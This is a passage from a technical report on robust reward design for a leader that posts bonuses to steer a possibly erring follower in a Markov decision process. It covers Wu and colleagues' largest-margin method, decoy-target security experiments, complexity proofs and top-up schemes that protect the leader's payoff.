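| One and two | 160 | 21 and 31 | 11 |

The first stage fixes the payoff at 220, so the second stage can only return a margin of 1. If the follower values the bonus of 31 at 29.5, an error of about 5 per cent, it skips task three and the leader earns 100. A leader that expects errors of this size would do better with tasks one and three. The follower would then skip task three only if it undervalued the bonus of 36 by more than 16 per cent. The method excludes this plan because it doesn't accept a lower payoff in exchange for a larger margin.

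### Three simulated attackers

Wu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated security problems. A defender sets up fake targets that an attacker can't tell from real ones. Reaching a real target is worth 1 to the attacker, and reaching a fake one is worth the bonus the defender put there. The process ends when the attacker reaches either kind. The defender has a total budget of 4 and earns 1 if the attacker ends at a fake target.

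Two of the environments are grids. The attacker chooses a direction and moves that way with probability 0.8, but slips to each side with probability 0.1. The smaller grid has 36 squares, two real targets and two fake ones. The larger has 100 squares and three of each. The description lists one square as both a real and a fake target, which is probably a misprint. The third environment is an attack graph, a network whose 13 nodes represent stages of an intrusion. It has four actions with random outcomes, one real target and two fake ones.

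In each environment, they compared the bonuses with the largest margin to whatever optimal bonuses the solver returned for the ordinary problem. To simulate adverse ties, they let the attacker choose the policy that was worst for the defender among all those within a tiny tolerance of the attacker's best. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, the result approaches $v^*$ exactly when the bonuses are robust to ties. The payoffs under adverse ties below are for the smallest tolerance in their tables:

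| | 6×6 grid | 10×10 grid | Attack graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best payoff with favourable ties | 0.433 | 0.495 | 0.655 |
| Ordinary bonuses, adverse ties | 0.398 | 0.494 | 0.248 |
| Largest-margin bonuses, adverse ties | 0.433 | 0.495 | 0.655 |
| Budget used by ordinary bonuses | 3.72 | 2.90 | 1.22 |
| Budget used by largest-margin bonuses | 3.99 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Largest margin | 0.087 | 0.061 | 1.333 |

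Breaking ties against the defender reduced its payoff by 8 per cent on the smaller grid and 62 per cent on the attack graph. The ordinary bonuses may already have been robust on the larger grid, but the solver's numerical precision was too limited for Wu and colleagues to tell.

In the attack graph, the ordinary solution puts a bonus of 1.218 on one fake target and none on the other, while the largest-margin solution puts 2.667 on the first and 1.333 on the second. The harmful ties probably came from the second target. The defender gains 1 when the attacker ends there, but without a bonus the attacker has no reason to prefer it to another dead end.

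The other two margins are small. On the 6×6 grid, the two bonuses are 2.122 and 1.869, so a total error of 0.087 is about 4 per cent of either one. Real attackers could easily misjudge a fake host by more than that. The defender can do little to improve the margin because it has already used nearly all of its budget and must keep the payoff at 0.433.

The comparison also understates how well the ordinary approach can do. The ordinary bonuses left part of the budget unspent in all three environments, so the defender could have removed every harmful tie by adding a tiny amount to each fake target, as in the first of the three steps above (own derivation). The second stage's main benefit over this simple fix is its larger margin, and Wu and colleagues report no experiment comparing the two.

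One set of figures for the 6×6 grid doesn't fit the margin of 0.087 (own derivation). If the attacker can lose up to 0.001, the margin bound above limits the drop in the defender's payoff to $2\times0.001/0.087$, or about 0.023, but the reported payoff drops by 0.054, from 0.433 to 0.379. Solver error or a difference in scaling between the two calculations could explain this, but the true margin may also be smaller than 0.087. The figures for the other two environments are consistent with the bound. Even on the 6×6 grid, the interior-point bonuses did much better than the ordinary ones, which earned 0.107 at the same tolerance.

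### Noisy attackers and solving times

The largest-margin bonuses also did better against attackers that choose with noise. With $\tau=0.01$, they earned 0.429 on the 6×6 grid, against 0.335 for the ordinary bonuses, and 0.655 against 0.446 on the attack graph. On the 10×10 grid the difference was small, at 0.489 against 0.484. The ordinary bonuses improved very slowly as the attacker's choices became less noisy, and at $\tau=0.00001$ they earned only 0.500 on the attack graph.

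Wu and colleagues also computed the most that a defender could earn if it knew $\tau$ and planned for it. When $\tau$ was 0.01 or less, a defender using the largest-margin bonuses earned the same amount to three decimal places in every environment, even though those bonuses were designed for an exact attacker. Against a much noisier attacker, with $\tau=0.1$ on the 10×10 grid, it earned only 0.001, while a defender that knew the noise level could earn 0.194. A likely reason is that this model rewards the attacker for randomizing at every step, so a noisy attacker may prefer wandering to reaching a target and ending the process.

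Bisection typically took 10 to 20 steps. On a MacBook Air with an M2 processor, each step took between 0.2 and 354 seconds on the 6×6 grid and between 1.9 and 85 seconds on the 10×10 grid. Wu and colleagues suspect that the smaller grid was a harder instance. Steps were slowest when the proposed margin was slightly too large to achieve, because the solver then had to rule out every policy.

They conclude that the method scales to problems of practical size, and they state in the journal abstract that it adds no significant computation. The experiments support this only for problems about the size of a 36-square grid. On that grid, twenty steps at the longest reported time would take about two hours.

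## Why an efficient exact algorithm for the robust problem is unlikely

The usual argument that robust reward design is hard is suggestive, but it isn't a proof. It is based on the method of Wu and colleagues, which first computes $v^*$, the leader's best payoff when ties are broken in its favor, and then looks for the largest margin. Computing $v^*$ is the ordinary reward design problem, which is NP-hard. However, a problem can be easier than one step of a particular method for solving it. For example, sorting a list is one way to find its largest number, but a single pass through the list is faster.

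A second version of the argument comes closer to a proof. Suppose a method finds robust optimal bonuses without first computing $v^*$. The leader can then easily solve the follower's MDP with those bonuses, and the leader's payoff from the solution is $v^*$. So the leader can easily compute $v^*$ from any robust optimum. But some problems have no robust optimum, such as the three-task example with a budget of exactly 50. For those, a method could correctly return "none", which gives the leader no information about $v^*$. A proof therefore needs hard instances that have a robust optimum.

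### Knapsack with room for error

The following proof is original to this report. It uses the simplest leader in Wu and colleagues' model, a defender that earns 1 when the attacker reaches a fake target and nothing otherwise. Because every fake target is worth the same to the defender, the proof encodes the values of the knapsack items in the transition probabilities rather than in the defender's rewards. Ben-Porat and colleagues used a tree of the same shape for their hardness proof, but with equal probabilities and unequal leader rewards.

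Take $n$ items with values $v_i$, positive whole-number weights $w_i$ and a capacity $C$. The attacker enters the network at one of $n$ points, and enters at point $i$ with probability $v_i/\sum_j v_j$. From there it can go to a real target worth $w_i$ or to a fake one worth the bonus $b_i$. If $T$ is the set of points where the attacker chooses the fake target, the defender earns

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in T}v_i}{\sum_j v_j},$$

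apart from a constant factor for discounting.

Now require a margin of $1/(2n)$. For every point in $T$, the bonus must be at least $w_i+1/(2n)$. The other bonuses can be zero, which is at least 1 below the level at which they would change the attacker's choice. The cheapest way to induce $T$ with this margin therefore costs

$$\sum_{i\in T}w_i+\frac{|T|}{2n},$$

and the second term is at most $\tfrac12$. Give the defender a budget of $C+\tfrac12$. If the weights in $T$ add up to $C$ or less, the defender can afford $T$. If they add up to more than $C$, they add up to at least $C+1$, and it can't. The sets that the defender can induce with the required margin are exactly the sets that fit in the knapsack, so finding the best of them is NP-hard.

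In the three-task example, the attacker enters at the three points with probabilities 3/14, 5/14 and 6/14, and the budget is 50.5. Bonuses of $20\tfrac16$ and $30\tfrac16$ induce the second and third choices with a margin of $\tfrac16$ and together cost $50\tfrac13$. The defender earns 11/14, the same as the earlier 220 out of 280.

The proof also works when the payoff takes priority over the margin, as it does for Wu and colleagues. The weights are whole numbers, so the extra half unit of budget doesn't help, and $v^*$ is again the value of the best knapsack. The best plan leaves at least half a unit unspent, so a robust optimum always exists, and any algorithm that finds it solves the knapsack problem.

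The knapsack reduction proves only weak NP-hardness, which does not rule out a table-filling algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the numbers. The coverage reduction can be adapted to prove strong NP-hardness for general decision processes (own derivation). If its budget is raised from $k$ to $k+\tfrac12$, the leader can post bonuses at $k$ shops that exceed 1 by $\delta, 2\delta,\dots,k\delta$, where $\delta=1/(k(k+1))$, because the excess adds up to exactly $\tfrac12$. Every driver who can reach at least one of these shops then strictly prefers a particular one by at least $\delta$, and the budget still pays for no more than $k$ shops. All the numbers are small, so the robust problem is strongly NP-hard.

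### Deciding whether a robust optimum exists

A robust optimum exists except at isolated budgets, those that every optimal plan uses up completely, but no efficient algorithm can always recognize these budgets unless P = NP (own derivation).

This construction uses the same network, but each item's value equals its weight and the budget is exactly $C$. The defender wants the set with the largest total weight that doesn't exceed $C$. If some set's weights add up to exactly $C$, every optimal plan uses the whole budget and has no margin. If no set's weights do, the best plan leaves at least 1 unspent, which the defender can spread over its fake targets for a margin of at least $1/n$. A robust optimum therefore exists exactly when no subset of the weights adds up to $C$.

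For example, with weights of 10, 20 and 30 and a budget of 45, the best total is 40, and the defender can divide the remaining 5 between two fake targets for a margin of 2.5.

Deciding whether some subset of a list of weights adds up to a given number is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. A robust optimum exists exactly when no subset adds up to $C$, so deciding whether one exists is coNP-hard. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "no" has a proof that can be checked quickly. Here a subset that adds up to $C$ proves that there is no robust optimum, but nobody knows how to give a comparably short proof that one exists for every list of weights that has one. Deciding whether the leader can secure $v^*$ against adverse ties is also coNP-hard, because the two conditions are equivalent for this kind of leader.

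In practice, a leader can often guarantee that a robust optimum exists. For example, if it knows that all costs are whole numbers, it can add half a unit to a whole-number budget.

### Why the problem stays in NP

The robust problem is no harder than ordinary reward design, because a linear program finds the largest margin for any fixed policy (own derivation), even though a robust plan has to withstand infinitely many possible errors.

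Let $\pi$ be a deterministic policy and $c$ the margin. As in Wu and colleagues' method, it is enough to check the cases where the whole error falls on one bonus state $k$ and either raises its bonus by $c$ ($\sigma=1$) or lowers it by $c$ ($\sigma=-1$). For each case, the program has a number $u(s)$ for every state $s$ and requires

$$u(s)\ \ge\ R_F(s,a)+b(s)+\sigma c\,[s=k]+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,u(s')$$

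for every action $a$, where $[s=k]$ is 1 in state $k$ and 0 elsewhere. Any numbers that satisfy these inequalities are at least as large as the most the follower could earn from each state. The program then requires $\pi$ to earn that much from the start state:

$$u(s_0)\ \le\ V(\pi,R_F)+\sum_{s\in S_d}b(s)\,n_s(\pi)+\sigma c\,n_k(\pi).$$

Because $\pi$ is fixed, its visit counts $n_s(\pi)$ are known constants, and the unknowns $b$, $c$ and $u$ appear only in linear terms. The linear program maximizes $c$ within the budget. For Wu and colleagues' grid with 100 squares and three fake targets, it has six cases, about 600 unknowns and about 2,400 inequalities. Linear programs can be solved in time polynomial in the number of variables, inequalities and digits (Suilen and Pérez, 2026, *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*).

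The decision version of the problem is whether the leader can earn at least $K$ with a margin of at least $c$ on a budget of $B$. A policy can prove a "yes" answer, and one can check it by computing the leader's payoff from the policy and running the linear program. The decision problem is therefore in NP, and together with the knapsack proof this makes it NP-complete, like the version without a margin. Finding $v^*$, deciding whether a robust optimum exists and computing its margin can each be done by solving polynomially many such decision problems, so all of these tasks would have efficient algorithms if P = NP.

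Buchheim (2023), in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations*, gave a similar proof for two-level problems in which both parties solve linear programs. Researchers had long treated these problems as if they were in NP, but Buchheim found no published proof. Buchheim proves a "yes" answer with a basis, which is a list of the variables that determine the follower's solution. A pair of solutions, one for each party, would be a more natural proof, but it isn't obvious that a short pair exists. Once the basis is fixed, the remaining conditions are linear. A deterministic policy plays the same role in an MDP, although the leader in Buchheim's problem changes the follower's constraints and the leader in reward design changes the follower's rewards. Buchheim also covers a follower that breaks ties against the leader, which requires a longer list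 of bases.

### Robust problems that are harder than NP

Other kinds of robustness do raise the complexity. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Fei Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) studies a single decision-maker that must fix a deterministic policy before an adversary changes a limited number of the problem's parameters. Only one of the two versions it considers is known to be harder than NP.

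In the first version, the adversary lowers the rewards of up to $k$ terminal states. Suppose the decision-maker lands by chance in one of $3n$ states, and in each state the policy picks one of the same $n$ exits, each worth 1. The adversary then makes one exit worthless, so the policy should make all exits equally likely. This requires dividing the states' $3n$ probabilities into $n$ groups with equal sums, which is a strongly NP-hard problem. An efficient algorithm can still guarantee almost a fifth of the best worst-case payoff when there are two steps and one reward can change. With more steps and more changes, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction unless P = NP.

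This version is still in NP (own derivation). For a fixed policy, the damage from each lowered reward is the probability of reaching that state times the size of the reduction, so the adversary picks the $k$ reductions that do the most damage.

In the second version, the adversary changes where up to $k$ actions lead. These changes interact, because one change can send the process to a state where another does harm. Mannor, Mebel and Xu had already shown that finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke prove that finding the best policy is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ covers questions of the form "is there a choice that succeeds against every response?", where the outcome of any given choice and response is quick to check. If a $\Sigma_2^p$-hard problem were in NP, NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists expect.

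The proof makes the adversary solve a vertex cover problem, which means picking a few points of a network so that every link touches at least one of them. The adversary uses one change to divert the process from a link to one of its endpoints, and a second change at that endpoint to lead it to failure. The adversary does best if a small set of endpoints covers all the links. The policy determines which network the adversary faces.

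The difficulty of the robust problem therefore depends on how hard it is to find the worst case for one fixed candidate. Suilen and Pérez found the same pattern for uncertain transition probabilities. If the probabilities for each action can vary independently of all the others, a linear program evaluates a fixed policy and the whole problem is in NP. If the uncertainty links the actions within a state, the best upper bound they prove is PSPACE, the same class that came up for followers with unknown motives.

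*On the Complexity of Robust Bilevel Optimization With Uncertain Follower's Objective* (Buchheim, Henke and Hommelsheim, 2021) studies the closest problem to reward design, in which a leader is also unsure what the follower wants. If each coefficient in the follower's objective can lie anywhere in an interval, the leader's problem can be $\Sigma_2^p$-hard, even when the follower's own problem is easy and the version without uncertainty is no harder than NP.

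The margin problem avoids this difficulty because it requires one policy to remain a best response under every error. If the leader instead allowed the follower's behaviour to change and asked only for the lowest payoff that an error of a given total size could cause, even evaluating one set of bonuses would be NP-hard (own derivation). In the three-task example, let the leader post bonuses of 20, 40 and 60, which exceed the follower's costs by 10, 20 and 30. The margin is the smallest excess, 10. But if the errors can add up to 50 and ties go against the leader, the worst error makes the follower drop the most valuable set of tasks whose excesses total at most 50. Finding that set is the original knapsack problem, and the leader loses 220 of its 280. *The robust bilevel continuous knapsack problem with uncertain coefficients* (2019) reports that, in a related problem, even evaluating the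 leader's objective is NP-hard for many kinds of uncertainty.

According to *A Brief Introduction to Robust Bilevel Optimization* (2022), replacing a finite list of scenarios with all their mixtures can make a two-level problem harder. This replacement makes no difference for the margin, because the region of bonuses that sustain a fixed policy is convex.

### What solvers can still do

Any problem in NP has a mixed-integer program of polynomial size, so general-purpose solvers can attempt the margin problem. A $\Sigma_2^p$-hard problem has no such program unless NP = coNP. The programs in reward design also avoid a common difficulty in choosing the large constant $M$, because in a discounted MDP the formula from 2008 gives a usable value directly. For two-level linear problems in general, Kleinert and colleagues proved that checking whether a given $M$ is large enough is coNP-complete. Buchheim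 showed that one can still compute a safe value in polynomial time, though it may be far larger than necessary.

The linear program for a fixed policy can also shorten Wu and colleagues' bisection (own derivation). Whenever the solver finds a policy that achieves the proposed margin, the linear program computes that policy's largest margin exactly. The search can then use that margin as its lower bound instead of the midpoint it just tested. This doesn't help with the slowest steps, in which the solver must prove that no policy achieves the proposed margin.

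If there are only a few bonus states, the leader may not need a mixed-integer program (own derivation). Suppose there are $m$ bonus states and the leader requires a margin of at least $c$. The leader can list every allocation of bonuses within the budget on a grid with step size $c/m$. Rounding any bonuses with that margin down to the grid changes them by less than $c$ in total, so the intended policy is still a best response and any remaining ties are harmless. The leader solves the follower's MDP at each grid point, uses the linear program to find the resulting policy's margin, and keeps the policy with the highest payoff among those with a margin of at least $c$. The result is the exact optimum for that margin because the grid is used only to find candidate policies.

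For Wu and colleagues' three security problems, with a budget of 4 and their reported margins, this search needs 28 grid points for the attack graph, about 4,300 for the smaller grid and about 1.3 million for the larger one. Each point requires solving an MDP with at most about 100 states. The search can't rule out a better payoff at a smaller margin, so a leader that wants $v^*$ itself still needs the mixed-integer program or another way to compute it. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of bonus states. With 20 fake targets and a margin of one fiftieth of the budget, the search would need more than $10^{41}$ points.

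## Combining approximation with robustness

Finding the best robust bonuses exactly is NP-hard even on trees, since the knapsack proof above uses a tree two steps deep. But STAR approximates the ordinary problem on trees if the leader can slightly exceed its budget. A natural plan is to let STAR choose the target policy and then spend slightly more to protect it against the follower's errors. Ben-Porat and colleagues have two results related to this plan, but neither gives useful protection against errors that harm the leader.

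### STAR's dependence on ties

STAR's bonuses leave the follower exactly as well off as it is by default, so the default policy is still a best response. A follower that breaks ties against the leader can keep playing that policy, and the leader then earns no more than if it had offered no bonuses (own derivation). In the two-road example, STAR sets a bonus of 1 for turning left, but the driver can turn right without losing anything.

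Ben-Porat and colleagues state STAR's guarantee for any best response to its bonuses, but the lemma behind it proves only that some best response gives the promised payoff. This doesn't matter if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, as they assume, but without that assumption the two-road example contradicts the theorem. Their guarantees for DFAR have the same wording and the same problem.

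Their remedy, in an appendix, is to add a small top-up to the target action in every state:

$$2^{d(s)}\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest top-up. They call $d(s)$ the depth of the state, which normally means its distance from the start, but the proof works only if $d(s)$ counts the decisions still to come. Suppose the follower is indifferent between stopping at once, as the leader wants, and going on to a second junction. If the exponent is the distance from the start, stopping earns a top-up of $\eta$ and the target action at the second junction earns $2\eta$, so the follower goes on. If the exponent counts the remaining decisions, the two amounts are swapped and the follower stops.

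The doubling ensures that later top-ups combined can't outweigh an earlier one, because $1+2+4+\dots+2^{d-1}$ is less than $2^d$. This works on any process without cycles, but the protection is tiny when there are many decisions. With twenty decisions in a row, the top-ups add up to about a million times $\eta$, so a leader with 1 to spare can make the last target action better than a tied alternative by only about one millionth. A follower that calculates perfectly would still choose the target action, but almost any misperception would cancel out the difference.

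### A follower that helps the leader

Ben-Porat and colleagues' second step is the extension mentioned in the section on trees, in which the follower accepts a loss of up to $\delta$ to benefit the leader. Gan and colleagues' near-optimal follower has almost the same freedom but may use it to harm the leader.

The two-road example has three states, counting the two exits, so with $\delta=0.09$ the modified algorithm uses a grid of $0.09/3=0.03$ and posts 0.99, the largest grid amount below 1. A helpful driver turns left, giving up 0.01. However, the theorem guarantees the leader its best payoff from every policy within $\delta$ of the follower's best. Turning right is such a policy, and it earns the app nothing. It is also the driver's best choice, so the guarantee fails even for a follower that makes no errors.

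A willingness to sacrifice $\delta$ lowers the required bonus by $\delta$, to 0.91 here, while a tendency to err by $\delta$ raises it by $\delta$, to 1.09.

### Adding the same amount to every target action

The top-ups don't need to double if every branch of the tree ends after the same number of steps (own derivation). Suppose STAR chooses a target policy, and the leader posts the gap plus a fixed amount $\mu$ on the target action in every state the policy can reach. Let $h(s)$ be the number of steps remaining from state $s$, and $V_s$ the follower's default value there.

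At the last decision, the target action with its gap bonus is worth $V_s$, so the top-up raises it to $V_s+\mu$. One step earlier, the follower collects $\mu$ immediately and another $\mu$ at whichever state comes next. Working back to the start in this way gives

$$\text{value of the target action in } s = V_s+\mu\,h(s).$$

Any other action is worth at most $V_s+\mu(h(s)-1)$, because the follower misses the top-up in $s$ and can collect at most one in each later step. The target action is therefore worth at least $\mu$ more than any other action in every state the policy reaches.

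The top-ups use at most $\mu|S|$. With STAR's allowance for rounding, the leader needs a budget of

$$B+(\varepsilon+\mu)|S|,$$

and a follower without errors gives it at least the best payoff for $B$, however it breaks ties. With the alternative method that rounds the leader's values instead of the gaps, the leader needs only $B+\mu|S|$ and loses a small chosen fraction of its payoff.

The lead also protects against misperception. The follower can collect each bonus at most once, so misjudging the bonuses by a total of less than $\mu$ can't change its choices. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the margin is at least $\mu$. If the follower misjudges every reward, including its own, by less than $\mu/(2H)$, the value of the target action falls by less than $\mu/2$ and the value of any alternative rises by less than $\mu/2$, so the follower still does what the leader wants. With a horizon of $H=5$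 steps and $\mu=0.1$, each reward can be wrong by almost 0.01. Zhang and Parkes's 2008 tolerance has the same form, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $H$.

To bound the damage from a near-optimal follower, one can add up what it loses by each departure from the target. The follower's total loss equals the average sum, over the steps of the trip, of the amount it gives up by its action there, assuming that it chooses perfectly afterwards. Banihashem and colleagues use this identity in their own analysis and describe it as well known. The first departure costs the follower at least $\mu$, so a follower that loses at most $\delta$ departs with probability at most $\delta/\mu$. Until it departs, the leader earns exactly what it planned. If the leader's rewards lie between 0 and 1, it therefore loses at most

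$$\frac{H\delta}{\mu}.$$

The argument can fail if some branches are longer than others. Suppose the target action leads to a short branch or a long one with equal probability, while another action always leads to the long one. The long branch contains more top-ups, so they may make the other action more attractive. The leader can fix this by adding waiting states to the short branches and posting top-ups there too, at extra cost.

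Deterministic processes without cycles don't need branches of equal length. The leader posts the gap plus $\mu$ at each step of the chosen path, which takes at most $H\mu$ more budget than posting the gaps alone. A follower that leaves the path can rejoin it only further along, so it misses at least one extra $\mu$, and every other path is worth at least $\mu$ less to it. A follower with a deterministic policy that loses at most $\delta<\mu$ must therefore take the chosen path. Combined with the scheme that rounds only the leader's rewards, this gives a leader with a budget of $B+H\mu$ a payoff within any chosen fraction of the best possible with a budget of $B$.

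### Adding in proportion to the leader's rewards

A leader that cares only about its payoff, not which policy the follower plays, can do better (own derivation). Suppose that bonuses $b$ make the target policy $\pi$ a best response and that the leader's rewards are never negative. In each state that $\pi$ can reach, the leader adds a small top-up $c(s,a) = \lambda R_L(s,a)$ to the follower's reward for the target action $a$.

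Let $\pi'$ be any policy within $\delta$ of the follower's best under the new bonuses. Then

$$V(\pi',R_F+b)+V(\pi',c)\ \ge\ V(\pi,R_F+b)+V(\pi,c)-\delta.$$

The first term on the left is no larger than the first term on the right, because $\pi$ is a best response to $b$. Removing both gives $V(\pi',c)\ge V(\pi,c)-\delta$. Under the target policy, the top-ups are worth exactly $\lambda$ times the leader's payoff. Under $\pi'$ they are worth at most $\lambda$ times the leader's payoff, since the follower collects top-ups only on target actions. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives

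$$V(\pi',R_L)\ \ge\ V(\pi,R_L)-\frac{\delta}{\lambda}.$$

If the leader's rewards are at most 1, these top-ups use no more than $\lambda|S|$, and often far less, because target actions that earn the leader nothing get no top-up. For the same upper limit on the extra budget, the bound on the loss is smaller than with equal top-ups by a factor of $H$. When $\delta=0$, the leader loses nothing however small $\lambda$ is, so these top-ups also repair ties without any doubling. The earlier tie-breaking step for Wu and colleagues' defender is a special case.

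On a tree, the leader can combine this with STAR. With a budget of $B+(\varepsilon+\lambda)|S|$, the leader gets at least the best payoff for $B$ minus $\delta/\lambda$, even against the worst follower that gives up at most $\delta$. No robust plan with budget $B$ can exceed that best payoff, because it assumes favourable ties and no errors. For example, if the tree has 100 states, the budget is 10, and the leader can spend another 1 on top-ups, it can set $\lambda=0.01$. A follower that gives up 0.001 then reduces its payoff by at most 0.1.

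The follower's behaviour can still change under these top-ups. If the follower misjudges each reward by at most $e$, it may make a choice that is worth up to $2He$ less to it than its true best choice, so the leader may lose up to $2He/\lambda$. With equal top-ups, small enough errors have no effect.

The same idea explains the $2\sqrt{\delta}$ in the bound that Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove for robust contracts. If the leader moves the payments a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards its revenue, it loses about $\delta/\lambda$ to the follower's errors and gives away up to $\lambda$ of its payoff. The sum of these losses is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{\delta}$, where it is about $2\sqrt{\delta}$. They also show that in some contract problems the loss comes arbitrarily close to the bound. In reward design, the top-ups count against the budget but don't reduce the leader's payoff, so only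 the loss from the follower's errors remains.

### The three tasks with two units to spare

In the tree version of the three-task example, the best plan for a budget of 50 pays for tasks two and three and earns the leader 73.3 on average. If the leader has 52, it can spend the extra 2 on top-ups. Equal top-ups give bonuses of 21 and 31. Proportional top-ups divide the 2 in the ratio 100 to 120, which gives bonuses of 20.91 and 31.09.

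The last column below allows the follower any deterministic policy that costs it at most 0.35 on average (own derivation).

| Bonuses for tasks two and three | Total | Payoff with adverse ties | Lowest payoff when $\delta=0.35$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 and 31 | 52 | 73.3 | 33.3 |
| 20.91 and 31.09 | 52 | 73.3 | 40 |

With equal top-ups, the follower gives up 1 if it skips either task when that task comes up, or a third on average. It can therefore skip task three, which hurts the leader most. With proportional top-ups, the follower would lose 0.36 by skipping task three, which is too much, so it can skip only task two.

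A leader with a budget of 52.1 could post rewards of 21.05 and 31.05. The follower would then lose 0.35 by skipping either task. Gan and colleagues' definition rules this out because it only allows responses whose loss is strictly less than $\delta$. The leader would keep the full 73.3.

But the leader could avoid most of the loss without more money by paying for tasks one and three instead, with bonuses of 16 and 36. The follower would then lose 2 on average by skipping either task, far more than 0.35, so the leader would be sure of 60. STAR doesn't choose this plan because it selects the target as if the follower made no errors, and the leader adds protection only afterwards.

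Gan and colleagues found the same weakness in one-shot games. They construct a game with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which the best strategy against an exact follower falls at least a quarter short of the best robust payoff. So does the most cautious strategy, which prepares for every possible response. A leader therefore can't in general get close to the robust optimum by solving either of these simpler problems.

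In reward design, the leader can reduce the problem by trying several planning budgets. STAR's table already contains the best plan it can find for each budget on the grid. For each plan, the leader can spend the rest of the total budget on top-ups and compute the worst payoff a near-optimal follower could cause. If the follower may randomize, this computation is a linear program. The leader then keeps the plan with the highest guaranteed payoff. In the example, a planning budget of 40 leaves 12 for top-ups and leads to tasks one and three. The search can only improve on the guarantee above, but it doesn't ensure the result is close to the best robust plan.

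### States that the follower rarely reaches

In the example, the follower faces each task only a third of the time, so a lead of 1 on a task adds only a third to its expected reward. If the follower reaches a state with probability $p$, ignoring a lead of $\mu$ there lowers its expected reward by $p\mu$. The leader therefore needs a lead of $\delta/p$ to rule out every such deviation by a near-optimal follower.

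This requirement appears in work on attackers that alter an agent's environment to make it adopt a chosen policy. In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), the target action in a state has to beat each alternative by at least $\epsilon$ divided by a visit frequency, which is how often the agent would be in the state if it took the alternative there and followed the target policy everywhere else. Banihashem and colleagues add $\epsilon$ divided by the visit frequency in their exact solution for processes where actions don't affect which state comes next.

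Suppose a driver starts at one of 1,000 equally likely junctions, each with its own coupon. To prevent every deviation, the app needs a lead of $1000\delta$ at each junction, or a million times $\delta$ in total. A lead of $10\delta$ at each junction costs a hundredth as much, but the driver can then deviate at up to 100 junctions. If each detour is worth the same, the app loses at most a tenth of its payoff (own derivation). A leader that wants a good average can therefore accept some disobedience in rare states, but one that must prevent a particular action, however rarely it is possible, has to pay the full amount.

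Banihashem and colleagues' designer, which has to keep the follower away from forbidden actions, is of the second kind. They simplify the problem by making the designer force one particular permitted policy. They prove that this adds at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S||A|}$$

to the designer's objective, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the lowest positive visit frequency of any state under any deterministic policy. With 25 states, four actions, $\epsilon=0.1$ and a lowest frequency of 0.01, this is 100.

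The simplified problem is still hard, so they search locally. Their algorithm starts from the permitted policy that performs best under the original rewards. It then bans one of the policy's actions at a time, beginning with those that look most expensive to induce, and keeps any change that improves the objective. They tested it on three small navigation problems. The objective is the size of the reward changes minus the agent's performance under the original rewards, so lower is better:

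| Problem | Best-performing permitted policy | Policy chosen to be cheap to induce | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a cliff edge | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Avoiding an action that could be hacked | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Keeping off the grass | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the second problem, the agent can reach the forbidden goal only 20 per cent of the time. The local search steers it to the less valuable of the two permitted goals, because that takes smaller reward changes. These changes are robust by construction, since every policy within $\epsilon$ of the agent's best is acceptable. But the search guarantees only that its result is at least as good as its starting point. Banihashem and colleagues prove a bound on that starting point relative to the optimum, but the bound is weak when some states are rarely visited.

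### What the extra budget buys

At some budgets, no method can protect the leader without extra money. With exactly 1 to spend in the two-road example, the app can create a tie but not a lead. Gan and colleagues' remedy for one-shot games is to mix in a strategy that strongly favours the intended response. If the cheapest way to induce the target uses the whole budget, no affordable set of bonuses gives the target a lead, so the leader has no such strategy to mix in (own derivation).

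Robust bonuses also have to leave the follower better off. The follower can always keep its default policy, and bonuses never lower that policy's value, so a target that beats it by $\delta$ must be worth at least $\delta$ more to the follower than the default was without bonuses. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove a corresponding result for contracts, where the follower's payoff is at least $\delta$ whenever an optimal robust contract gives the leader a positive payoff. STAR is efficient because the smallest bonuses that induce a target leave the follower's value unchanged, and this property cannot hold for robust bonuses. The top-ups avoid this problem because the leader adds them after STAR has finished.

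Equal top-ups don't always give the smallest total bonus needed for protection. On the navigation map in the first section, the compromise route consists of two roads, so equal top-ups use $2\mu$. A single top-up of $\mu$ on the second road would be enough, because no other route uses that road. Once the leader has chosen a target, a linear program can find the smallest total bonus that gives the target a required lead. The top-up formulas only give an upper bound on how much the leader needs.

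The method also doesn't solve Wu and colleagues' problem of finding the largest margin while keeping the payoff at exactly the best level for the original budget. It reaches that payoff by spending more than that budget, and its margin may be smaller than the largest one available for the same money.

The proportional top-ups work on any decision process, not just trees, and with or without cycles, as long as the leader has bonuses that make a good policy a best response. An approximation algorithm for another class of processes would therefore also give a robust guarantee, at an additional cost of at most $\lambda|S|$ (own derivation). For general decision processes, the coverage reduction limits what such an algorithm could achieve.

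### Related attempts

The nearest published precedent for this two-stage approach concerns contracts. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) studies a leader that pays a far-sighted follower over several steps and sees the resulting states but not the follower's actions. The first algorithm finds payments that would earn the leader at least the optimum if the follower did as recommended, but the follower could gain slightly by disobeying. The second adjusts the payments so that obeying is a best response, and the leader loses only a little. This extends a known result for one-shot contracts.

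In Bollini and colleagues' model, the leader can make later payments depend on the whole history, so it can threaten to pay less if events suggest that the follower disobeyed. Instead of storing every history, the algorithm tracks only the total future payoff the leader has promised the follower. Bollini and colleagues prove that if payments may depend only on the current state and time, even an approximate solution is NP-hard to find. Fixed bonuses are closer to this harder case. Bollini and colleagues' repair also solves a different problem from the top-ups, because it makes obedience a best response but doesn't protect the leader against a follower that breaks ties badly or makes further errors.

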